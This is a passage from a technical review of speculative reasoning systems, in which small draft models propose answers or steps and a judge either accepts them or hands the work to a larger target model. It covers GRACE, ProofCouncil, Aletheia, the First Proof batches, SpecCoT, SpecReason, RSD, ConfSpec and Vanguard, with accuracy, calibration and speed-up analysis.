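The fallback's average score on a benchmark would overstate $a_0$, so a designer should measure it on pools where every candidate is known to be wrong. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, Qwen3-4B's fresh attempts succeeded less than half as often when all four earlier candidates were wrong as when at least two were right.

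On the hardest problems, every available system fails. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports how four systems did on ten such problems. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, so handing it from one system to another would have gained nothing. A milder form of this may explain why removing rejection lowered SCoT's accuracy on Olympiad problems by only 1.4 points.

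However, the drafts and the fallback don't always fail on the same problems. GLM-5.2 usually solved the terminal task that Qwen3.5-9B failed 32 times. A fallback that is much stronger than the draft model, or has different weaknesses, can keep $a_0$ high even on hard problems.

### 263 decisions about tables of data

*GRACE*, presented in November 2026, provides most of the numbers in the formula for a complete system. Its questions about tables of data include how ticket prices vary between passenger classes. In the main tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fills every role, including writing and judging the candidates.

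The model first reads 20 rows of the table and writes a description of each column. Up to four agents then each write a Python program and run it. One agent gets no special instructions, and the others get instructions to work in different ways, such as guarding against missing values or taking the most direct route. An agent can repair a program that crashes or returns its result in the wrong form, so the selector compares only programs that ran.

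With four candidates, two knockout matches leave two finalists. A final judge, called the guardrail, reads each finalist's program and a preview of its result, and either accepts one or rejects both. It doesn't see the two candidates that lost. If one of those was the only correct candidate, the guardrail would be right to reject both finalists, but this would count as a false rejection.

After a rejection, all the agents start again. The temperature rises from 0.65 to 1.0 and the working styles rotate. Each agent gets a criticism of its own previous program and must add a new check to its code, not just fix the symptom. If the system runs out of retries, it returns a diagnosis instead of an answer.

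The 263 decisions come from a run on 246 questions with four agents and up to four retries. The selector rejected 6 of the 59 all-wrong pools (10.2%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%) and 11 of the 204 pools that held a correct candidate (5.4%). A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the counts don't firmly establish that the underlying rejection rates differ.

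The stronger model correctly rejected six all-wrong pools, so retrying after those rejections could have added at most six right answers.

The selector accepted 246 candidates, one per question, so the system never returned a diagnosis in this run. Of the accepted answers, 176 (about 72%) were right. If the selector had also rejected the other 53 all-wrong pools and made the same choices elsewhere, 176 of 193 accepted answers (about 91%) would have been right.

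This would make the answers more reliable, but it wouldn't add any right ones unless retries succeeded on the 53 newly rejected questions. In the actual run, almost half of the questions with a rejected pool ended with a right answer. Retries succeeded more often when the rejected pool already held a correct candidate, and rarely when every candidate was wrong. *GRACE* gives no exact counts, because so few pools were rejected. If retries succeeded on one in ten of the 53 questions, the system would answer about 181 of the 246 correctly, or 74%.

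A separate experiment varied the number of agents and retries on the same questions:

| Agents | No retries | Up to 4 retries | Up to 10 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Two | 56.1% | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| Four | 61.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% |

Retries helped a single agent far more than they helped four agents. An accepted answer ends the process, so the single agent's gain of about 68 correct answers must come from questions where its first attempt failed to run or was rejected by the guardrail. Those make up at least 28% of the questions, whereas the four-agent run had only 17 rejections in total. The guardrail may be more likely to reject a candidate it sees alone, because when it sees two finalists it is drawn to comparing them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

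The single agent's 39% also looks low compared with the 62.9% accuracy of a random pick from the four-agent pools. False rejections may explain part of the difference. Without retries, a rejected answer counts as a miss even if it was right, so some of the improvement from retries may come from recovering correct answers that the guardrail had rejected.

Compared with one agent and no retries, two agents with four retries gained 79 correct answers and lost only one. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 74 and lost 11 at its best setting. On a second benchmark of 400 simpler questions, four retries with one agent raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.8% to 84.5%.

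When choosing among the candidates, the selector was only modestly more accurate than a vote. On the 263 pools, a vote was right 63.1% of the time and the selector 66.9%, while perfect selection would have been right 77.6% of the time. The selector closed 26% of the gap between voting and perfect selection, similar to GenSelect's 30% after repeated runs. In 64% of the pools, no two candidates gave equivalent results, so a vote could not favor any of them.

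### Solving, redrafting or giving no answer

After rejecting every draft, a system can have the target model solve the problem, draft a new pool or return no answer. To compare these options, suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being correct on 72 of 100 problems and no chance on the other 28. With five drafts per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct draft, is about 60%.

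Redrafting works much better after a false rejection than after a correct one. A false rejection can happen only on a problem that the draft model sometimes solves, so a second pool has an 83% chance of containing a correct chain. After a correct rejection, the chance is only about 25%, because 28 of the 40 all-wrong pools come from problems that the draft model never solves. The same effect could explain why all-wrong pools rarely recovered in *GRACE*, although its retries also used feedback.

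The next table keeps the earlier values, with $s=0.8$, $f=0.1$, $r=0.5$, $a_1=0.7$ and $a_0=0.3$. The numbers are expected results per 100 problems.

| Response | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| Reject and return no answer | 48 | 26 | 26 |
| Reject and redraft once, then return no answer after a second rejection | 56 | 35 | 9 |
| Reject and have the target model solve the problem | 58 | 42 | 0 |

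If wrong answers carry no penalty, the target model is the best fallback here. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, returning no answer scores 22, redrafting scores 21 and the target model scores 16. This agrees with the threshold rule. With this penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong, and the target model solves 30% of the problems whose drafts all failed.

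The more times a system redrafts, the less likely it is to return no answer. If the draft model can't solve a problem and the selector rejects each all-wrong pool independently with probability $r$, the chance that it rejects $k$ pools in a row is $r^k$. For five pools, that is 59% with $r=0.9$, 3% with $r=0.5$ and one in 100,000 with $r=0.1$. Otherwise, the selector accepts a wrong answer. A selector's judgments of the same problem are not independent, so it may reject every pool for some problems. Even so, limiting retries protects accuracy as well as saving computation.

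*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes redrafting much further. An author model writes a proof, a critic looks for gaps, and the author revises, repeating this for up to 24 hours. Both roles use GPT-5.5 Pro. The critic normally keeps the earlier rounds in its context, but the system resets it every three rounds and approves a proof only if a fresh critic also accepts it.

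On one First Proof problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven intermediate versions of the proof, all of which fresh critics rejected. The human referees agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete. A critic that has followed a proof through many revisions may come to share the author's assumptions.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), offers more evidence for using a fresh judge. Models reviewing their own mathematical claims rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it examined. The researchers chose many of those 206 deliberately, so the 10% rejection rate isn't an estimate for the whole set, but the models had clearly been too lenient with their own claims.

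A fresh critic can still accept a wrong proof or reject one that is essentially correct. ProofCouncil accepted a wrong proof that relied on a technical claim its references didn't support. When Schmitt and colleagues later used GPT-5.5 Pro to assess that proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as substantial only after reading the human solution. On another problem, ProofCouncil's critic rejected every version, but the system submitted one anyway, and the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. If the system had withheld every proof that its critic rejected, it would have lost one of its six successes.

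Revising a rejected proof can also keep a system working on an approach that won't succeed. ProofCouncil often kept patching one specific flaw without getting closer to a full solution. Running several separate attempts might help, but would cost more. ProofCouncil already cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. On the nine problems where the comparison was meaningful, ProofCouncil solved six and the single query solved four.

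### Withheld answers in research mathematics

A wrong proof of a research result can take an expert hours to check, which is a good reason for a system to return nothing when its proof is too likely to be wrong. Google DeepMind designed its mathematics agent Aletheia with this in mind. Feng, Jung and colleagues regard reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026).

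Two versions of the agent, based on different Gemini models, attempted the ten problems of First Proof's first batch in February 2026. Both submitted solutions to the same six problems. For the other four, each version either reported finding no solution or produced nothing within the time limit, so a missing answer here doesn't always mean that the agent rejected its drafts.

Experts judged four of version A's six solutions correct and two wrong or inadequate. Version B had five correct solutions, although two of seven experts considered one of them incomplete, and its sixth was based on a misreading of the problem. At least one version solved each of the six problems, which Feng and colleagues present as a best-of-two result. However, people chose the better solution for each problem, so the result measures how often at least one of two attempts was correct. Choosing between the two solutions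 at random would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average.

Gemini 3 Deep Think checked 13 drafts before submission and marked each one correct, fixable or wrong. It rejected one and had two revised, but it passed all three solutions that experts later rejected, one of them after a revision. Most of the withholding must have happened earlier, inside the agent, where a verifier reviews each proof and can send it back. The report doesn't show whether any discarded draft was correct, so the number of false rejections is unknown.

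In First Proof's second batch, none of the four systems deliberately withheld an answer. Abouzaid and colleagues received 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault in ProofCouncil's run caused the one gap. Referees often found that the AI solutions treated routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Such proofs are hard to reject because most of their text is sound.

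For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to withhold an answer rather than give a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a withheld answer scored 0. Jiang and colleagues summarise the official results, which count a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Siege was the only one of the five systems to withhold any answers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists it as an Anthropic system that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

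The table includes the ten-problem results from all three batches for which counts of each outcome are available.

| System | Batch | Right | Not right | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, version A | First | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Aletheia, version B | First | 5 (one disputed) | 1 | 4 |
| ProofCouncil | Second | 6 | 3 | 1 (technical fault) |
| ProofCouncil | Third | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Third | 7 | 3 | 0 |
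| MerLean | Third | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Third | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Third | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The batches had different problems and the systems used different models, so the table can't show how withholding answers affected any one system. But withholding doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. Siege was right on three of the five problems it answered, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and was right on seven.

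The penalty still matters for a system that often fails. If every right answer scored 1 and every other submission scored −1, Siege would get 1 point and MerLean would get −2, even though MerLean had one more right answer. If Siege had submitted five more wrong proofs, it would have got −4.

ProofCouncil failed on only one of the ten problems, so it must have solved at least four of the five that Siege withheld. GPT-6 Astra failed on three, so it must have solved at least two of the five. Using ProofCouncil as a fallback for the problems Siege rejected would therefore have given at least 80% accuracy on them, but it would have been expensive. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil's run on all ten problems cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $36.

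In much larger collections of problems, far more go unanswered. In October 2026, OpenAI released results for 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model, and nothing for the other nine in ten or so. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many correct proofs it may have discarded.

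A formal proof checker can remove almost all of the selector's errors. The system has to write each proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. For invalid proofs, $r$ is close to 1 in this setting, so the number of right answers depends almost entirely on how many proofs the agent can find. A simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them solved the same Erdős problems but cost more to run on the hardest ones.

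Jiang and colleagues point out that even a verified formal proof may express a different statement from the one intended. ProofCouncil made a similar mistake without formal proofs. Mathematicians reviewed its work on 21 research problems and found five complete solutions, two promising ones and two correct proofs of easier problems than the ones they had posed. They found no false proof among the solutions it claimed. The critic was unlikely to detect these substitutions because it shared the author's reading of the problem.

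## Selecting or rejecting at every reasoning step

In the pens problem, draft C correctly finds that 4 packs of 6 make 24 pens, then adds 5 instead of subtracting it. A selector that judges whole chains can only reject C entirely, and the target model then has to solve the problem from the start. A system that judges one step at a time can keep C's first step and reject only the second.

Several systems do this with the same loop:

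1. The draft model writes one or more candidates for the next step, which is often a short paragraph.
2. A judge accepts one candidate or rejects them all.
3. If the judge rejects them all, the target model writes the step.
4. The new step joins the chain, and the loop repeats until the chain reaches an answer.

Working step by step helps most when a few steps are much harder than the rest. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the draft model always gets 18 right and never the other two. Every whole chain it drafts will be wrong, but a step-level system with a good judge needs the target to write only those two steps.

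### The target model as judge

SpecCoT is the method most similar to SCoT. The target model writes the opening tokens of the chain because early mistakes tend to carry into later steps. After that, the draft model writes several candidates for each step, and the target model either picks the best one or rejects them all in a single forward pass.

Shi and colleagues trained neither model, and one of their pairs was the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek pair that SCoT uses. SCoT's target never chose None before training, but their untrained target rejected about 9% of the step pools on GSM8K and 16% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Shorter candidates or a different prompt could explain the difference. The rejection rates don't show how many rejections were correct.

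With this pair, SpecCoT was 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast as the target alone, but 5 to 12 points less accurate. On GSM8K it scored 83.5% and the target 91.6%. With QwQ-32B as the target, it lost 3 to 4 points on two benchmarks and gained 1 and 9 on the other two. The gains probably come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per problem, since QwQ often needs more than that to finish. Drafting more candidates per step lowered the rejection rate but didn't reliably raise accuracy.

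*SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses one draft per step, so the target has no alternatives to rank. The target grades the draft from 0 to 9 with a single token, and the system accepts it if the grade reaches a threshold such as 7. Grading takes about as long as generating one or two tokens. Across four pairs of models, SpecReason was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the target alone and 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate.

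The accuracy gain also depended on a token limit, because the draft models wrote shorter chains and more of them finished within 8,192 tokens. For one pair on AIME problems, the gain was 16.2 points with a 4,096-token limit and 4.7 points with 8,192. SpecReason is the step-checking method that did badly in Liu and He's comparison, which allowed at least 32,000 tokens. With the threshold at 7, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 68.5% to 38.3% for the DeepSeek pair. With the threshold at 9, average accuracy over five benchmarks was still 5.5 points below the target's, and the system was slightly slower than the target alone. The two studies used different models, which may account for part of the difference in results.

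### A reward model or the draft model as judge

In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a process reward model, a network trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Their method, RSD, accepts a draft step if it scores at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that a fixed cut-off gives the highest expected score when the target may write only a limited share of the steps. This resembles Chow's rule, since the target should take over where the drafts score worst.

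With a 7-billion-parameter draft model, a 72-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RSD scored 88.0% on MATH-500. The target alone scored 85.6% and needed about 4.4 times as much arithmetic. Over six benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.9 points. RSD needs a reward model suited to the task. On open-ended chat prompts, with a general reward model and a barely tuned threshold, RSD's answers beat a reference model's 18.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the target's answers.

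*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) uses a reward model to score several drafts. If none is good enough, the large model takes over.

In ConfSpec, by Liu and He, the draft model does most of the judging, but it has an easier question to answer. The draft model writes five steps ahead, and the target model writes its own version of each step in parallel. The draft model then judges whether the two versions of each step mean the same thing. If it is at least 90% confident, its judgment is final. Otherwise, the target model decides.

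With the DeepSeek pair, ConfSpec averaged 81.5% accuracy at 1.68 times the target's speed, compared with 82.0% for the target alone. With Qwen3 models, it averaged 86.2%, 0.1 points below the target, at 1.30 times the speed. Passing on uncertain cases was essential, since average accuracy with the DeepSeek pair fell to 60.9% when the draft model's verdict always stood.

ConfSpec saves time by working in parallel, but the target still writes a version of every step. Because the judge checks for agreement with the target, it tends to reject a correct draft when the target's version is wrong. A system that checks for correctness can keep such a draft.

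### Vanguard's separate judge

*Vanguard* does this with a judge that is separate from the draft and target models. Mao and colleagues built it for agents that work from images, such as screenshots of web pages. At each step, a 2-billion-parameter draft model samples four candidates, each with a few sentences of reasoning and one action. They use Jev, the decision model from the menu experiments, as the judge without further training. Jev receives the screenshot, the goal, the previous actions and one proposed action. For web tasks, the question begins, "Is this the correct next action toward completing the task?" The system keeps the action with the highest probability of "yes" if that probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter target model writes the step.

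Asking about each action separately avoids the menu format, in which Jev rarely rejected a list of wrong sums.

The main test uses Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. At each step, the agent chooses among about eight marked elements on the page and says what to do with the chosen element. One test set covers new tasks, and the other covers websites not used in tuning.

| Method | New tasks (820 steps) | New websites (975 steps) |
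|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 42.4% | 43.8% |
| Random pick from four drafts | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Target alone | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Vanguard | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Share of steps the target writes in Vanguard | 26% | 23% |

Across both sets, Vanguard was right on 156 steps that the target got wrong, and wrong on 105 that the target got right. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but the gain on new tasks, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

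The result involves three models, and much of the gain seems to come from the judge. When Jev chose among four samples from the *target* on the new tasks, with no fallback, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1%. This was more accurate than Vanguard but slower, taking about 1.36 times as long as a single target step.

Mao and colleagues also gave the same candidates to other judges and set each judge's threshold so that the target model wrote about the same share of steps. AndroidControl is a similar benchmark for phones.

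| Judge | Mind2Web, both sets | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| Target, grading from 0 to 9 as in SpecReason | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| Target, answering Jev's question | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| Jev | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| No judge, target alone | 63.8% | 48.8% |

When the target acts as judge, its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. On Mind2Web, it gave 77% of the selected actions a score above 0.95. Most thresholds therefore accept nearly the same steps, so a designer has little control over how often the target takes over. Jev's scores were more spread out and better calibrated. On average, they differed from the observed frequency of correct actions by 11 percentage points, compared with 28 for the target's.

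### Selection and fallback are both needed

Mao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. In every version with a fallback, the target writes the same share of steps.

| Candidates | How the system chooses | When the target takes over | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No choice | Never | 43.2% | 32.4% |
| Four | Highest score | Never | 57.4% | 44.4% |
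| One | No choice | Low score | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| Four | Highest score | At random | 58.9% | 45.1% |
| Four | Highest score | Low score | 66.6% | 51.0% |
| None | Target alone | Always | 63.8% | 48.8% |

Only the complete system beat the target. Selection alone can't fix a step that all four candidates get wrong, and fallback with a single draft hands over many steps that another draft would have got right. Adding random handovers to selection improved the score by only about a point, so the benefit of fallback depends on rejecting the right steps.

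The published counts also allow separate estimates of ranking and rejection. EB-ALFRED, the third benchmark in the table, consists of household-robot tasks.

| Measure | Mind2Web | AndroidControl | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a correct candidate first when there is one | 91% | 84% | 93% |
| Rejects the pool when the top candidate is wrong | 49% | 29% | 67% |
| Rejects the pool when the top candidate is right | 5% | 6% | 12% |
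| Target is right after replacing a wrong top candidate | 50% | 47% | 47% |

As with SCoT and *GRACE*, the judge ranks candidates much better than it rejects them. The ranking figures somewhat overstate its skill, because the four drafts often propose the same action, as they did on 40% of Mind2Web steps. The second row includes some pools with a correct candidate ranked below the top one, so it isn't exactly the rejection rate for all-wrong pools. A judge that accepts half of the wrong top candidates can still improve the system if it seldom rejects correct ones.

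### When a small draft model can beat the target

Mao and colleagues define headroom as the draft model's coverage minus the target's accuracy. If four drafts contain a correct action on 70% of steps and the target is right on 60%, the headroom is 10 points. Across 16 combinations of draft model, target and task, headroom had a correlation of 0.95 with Vanguard's gain over the target. The three largest headrooms were 8.9, 15.3 and 18.7 points, with gains of 8.1, 8.4 and 11.8 points respectively.

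Part of this correlation is built in, because the headroom and the gain are both calculated by subtracting the target's accuracy. A weak target therefore raises both, whatever the judge does. The 16 combinations also share models and tasks, so they are not independent.

Headroom is a useful first check on how much a new pair of models will gain from the judge, and measuring it requires only samples from the two models and an answer key. Before running the judge on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma draft model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma target, Mao and colleagues measured headrooms of 7.4, 11.3 and 1.8 points on development data for the three tasks. The gains on the test data were 5.0, 5.3 and 1.1 points.

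Vanguard can improve results even without positive headroom. In the main Mind2Web test, coverage was 62.8%, a point below the target's accuracy, but Vanguard still gained almost 3 points because the two models failed on different steps.

### What the threshold guarantees

If the judge's scores are calibrated, the threshold limits the error rate of accepted steps. A step with score $r$ is wrong with probability $1-r$, and the system accepts it only if $r\ge\tau$, so

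$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,1-r \mid r\ge\tau\,]\le 1-\tau$$

With a threshold of 0.9, at most 10% of accepted steps should be wrong on average. This requires the judge's scores to be calibrated for the selected candidates, not just for candidates in general, because the highest of several scores is more likely to be too high.

Suppose every draft gets the easy half of all steps right and the hard half wrong. The judge gives a right candidate a score of 0.9 nine times in ten and a wrong candidate 0.9 one time in ten. Otherwise it gives 0.1. This judge is perfectly calibrated for single candidates, because 90% of those it scores 0.9 are right.

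With four candidates, nearly every easy step has at least one that scores 0.9. If the judge's mistakes are independent, $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of the hard steps also have one. Only $1/(1+0.34)$, or about 74%, of the selected candidates that score 0.9 are right, so about 26% are wrong, although the threshold seems to allow only 10% errors.

If the winning drafts' scores are off by at most $\epsilon$, the limit becomes $1-\tau+\epsilon$. A designer should therefore measure calibration on the winning drafts, and do so again whenever the number of drafts changes. On Mind2Web, winning drafts with scores above 0.9 were right 84% of the time, so even Jev's scores were somewhat too high in that range.

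### When the scheme saves time

Drafting and judging take time at every step, whether or not the judge accepts a candidate. Let $t_{\text{draft}}$ be the time to draft all the candidates for one step, $t_{\text{judge}}$ the time to judge them, $t_{\text{target}}$ the time the target takes to write a step, and $\alpha$ the share of steps on which the judge accepts a draft. The average time per step is

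$$t_{\text{draft}}+t_{\text{judge}}+(1-\alpha)\,t_{\text{target}}$$

The system is faster than the target alone if this is less than $t_{\text{target}}$, which means

$$t_{\text{draft}}+t_{\text{judge}}<\alpha\,t_{\text{target}}$$

For Vanguard on Mind2Web, drafting a step took 1.26 seconds and judging it took 0.56, while the target model took 2.98 seconds per step. The judge accepted 76% of drafted steps, so the system spent 1.82 seconds per step on drafting and judging to save an average of 2.26 seconds of target time. On AndroidControl, it spent 1.99 seconds to save 2.02, so it gained almost nothing. The measured speed-ups were 1.15 to 1.17 times on the two Mind2Web sets and 1.06 times on AndroidControl. Each accepted draft saves more time when the target is larger. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma target, Vanguard was 1.33 to 1.36 times as fast as the target alone and also more accurate.

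With the 8-billion-parameter target, exact token-level speculation was the better choice for speed alone. EAGLE-3, a trained token-level method, made the target 1.55 to 1.61 times as fast on Mind2Web. Combining EAGLE-3 with Vanguard made it about 1.5 times as fast and kept an accuracy gain.

The condition also assumes that the number of steps stays the same. On AndroidWorld, where agents operate real phone apps, Vanguard's average step was 7% faster than the target's. But its episodes averaged 14.9 steps instead of 13.9, so it saved no time per episode.

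### Early rejection and accumulated errors

Unlike whole-chain selection, step-level rejection catches an error before later steps build on it. False rejections also waste less computation, because the target model rewrites a paragraph instead of a whole solution. But the judge makes many more decisions, and one false acceptance can make the rest of the chain wrong.

Suppose one step pool in ten is all-wrong and the judge rejects 80% of those. It then accepts a wrong step 2% of the time. If these errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that a chain of $n$ steps contains at least one is

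$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If each accepted step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of accepting at least one wrong step is 33% over 20 steps and 87% over 100. RSD's solutions to MATH-500 problems averaged 18 steps, and long reasoning chains can have far more. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 steps, the judge could let through a wrong step only about once in 400. With a calibrated judge, that would take a threshold of about 0.997, and few judges have enough data near that threshold for anyone to check their calibration there.

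Reasoning models often stop to reconsider an earlier step, and Pan and colleagues rely on this to repair some errors. If later steps repaired half of the errors, the risk over 20 steps would drop from 33% to 18%. But Liu and He point out that a small draft model usually can't recover from a bad step. Its next drafts go wrong too, and the target has to reject them, which also slows generation. SpecReason's large losses on AIME problems suggest that repair is unreliable when problems are hard.

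A judge of single steps also has less information. It can't compare final answers or use what comes later in the chain, such as a negative number of pens that reveals an earlier mistake. A step can also be true without helping to solve the problem.

Results from Liao and colleagues suggest that choosing the best candidate at every step adds little without a stronger model to fall back on. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% alone and 76.0% when a reward model picked the best of 16 candidates at each step. Picking the best of 16 whole solutions gave 82.2%, though with a larger reward model. RSD reached 82.6% with the smaller reward model, drafting each step once and having a 7-billion-parameter target model rewrite the steps that scored badly.

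SCoT and SpecCoT come closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches, since both used the same DeepSeek models. SpecCoT reported larger speed-ups on GSM8K and MATH, while SCoT reported larger ones on GaoKao. SCoT scored 87.0% on GSM8K, against 83.5% for SpecCoT. But SCoT's models had extra training and its timings left out the final answer, so these results don't show which approach is better.

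### From screens to written reasoning

Several features of Vanguard's agent tests may not carry over to written reasoning. In the three main benchmarks, the agent starts every step from the correct history, even if its previous action was wrong, so errors can't accumulate as they would in a reasoning chain. Even so, Vanguard got every evaluated step right on only 19.9% of Mind2Web tasks, compared with 18.0% for the target.

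Mao and colleagues also ran complete episodes, in which an agent's mistakes affect its later steps. In two simple grid-world tasks with 100 episodes each, Vanguard succeeded in 86% and 65% of episodes, compared with 61% and 36% for the target alone. On the 116 more realistic tasks of AndroidWorld, Vanguard succeeded on 29.3% and the target on 28.0%, a difference of one or two tasks.

The judge also relies on the screenshot, which is evidence the draft model didn't write. Without it, accuracy on Mind2Web fell from 66.6% to 63.1%, slightly below the target model's. A text-only mathematics problem has no screenshot, so the judge has to check the calculation itself.

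Vanguard's judge normally doesn't see the reasoning behind an action. When Mao and colleagues showed it the reasoning, accuracy on Mind2Web fell to 62.5%, apparently because a fluent argument made wrong actions more convincing. In written mathematics, the judge has to read the argument, because the argument is the step it is judging.

The judge nevertheless did well on mathematics. Jev scored 66.6 out of 100 on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a written solution. The score balances finding errors with recognising correct solutions. A reward model trained for mathematics scored 63.0, and the general model Qwen3-32B scored 61.0. Jev also picked one of four complete solutions to each of 400 MATH-500 problems, with no option to reject all four. Its picks were right 82.8% of the time, against 79.7% for the reward model's picks and 73.8% for a single draft.

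These tests measure how well Jev finds errors and ranks solutions, not whether step-level speculation improves on the target. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, the complete system scored 69.4% with the target writing about 12% of the steps. The score was almost the same when a trained reward model was the judge, while a single draft scored 58.5%. On text-only mathematics, Mao and colleagues compared the complete system with the target on only 50 problems from MATH-500. Vanguard solved 40 and the target solved 39, and Vanguard was 1.2 times as fast on average.
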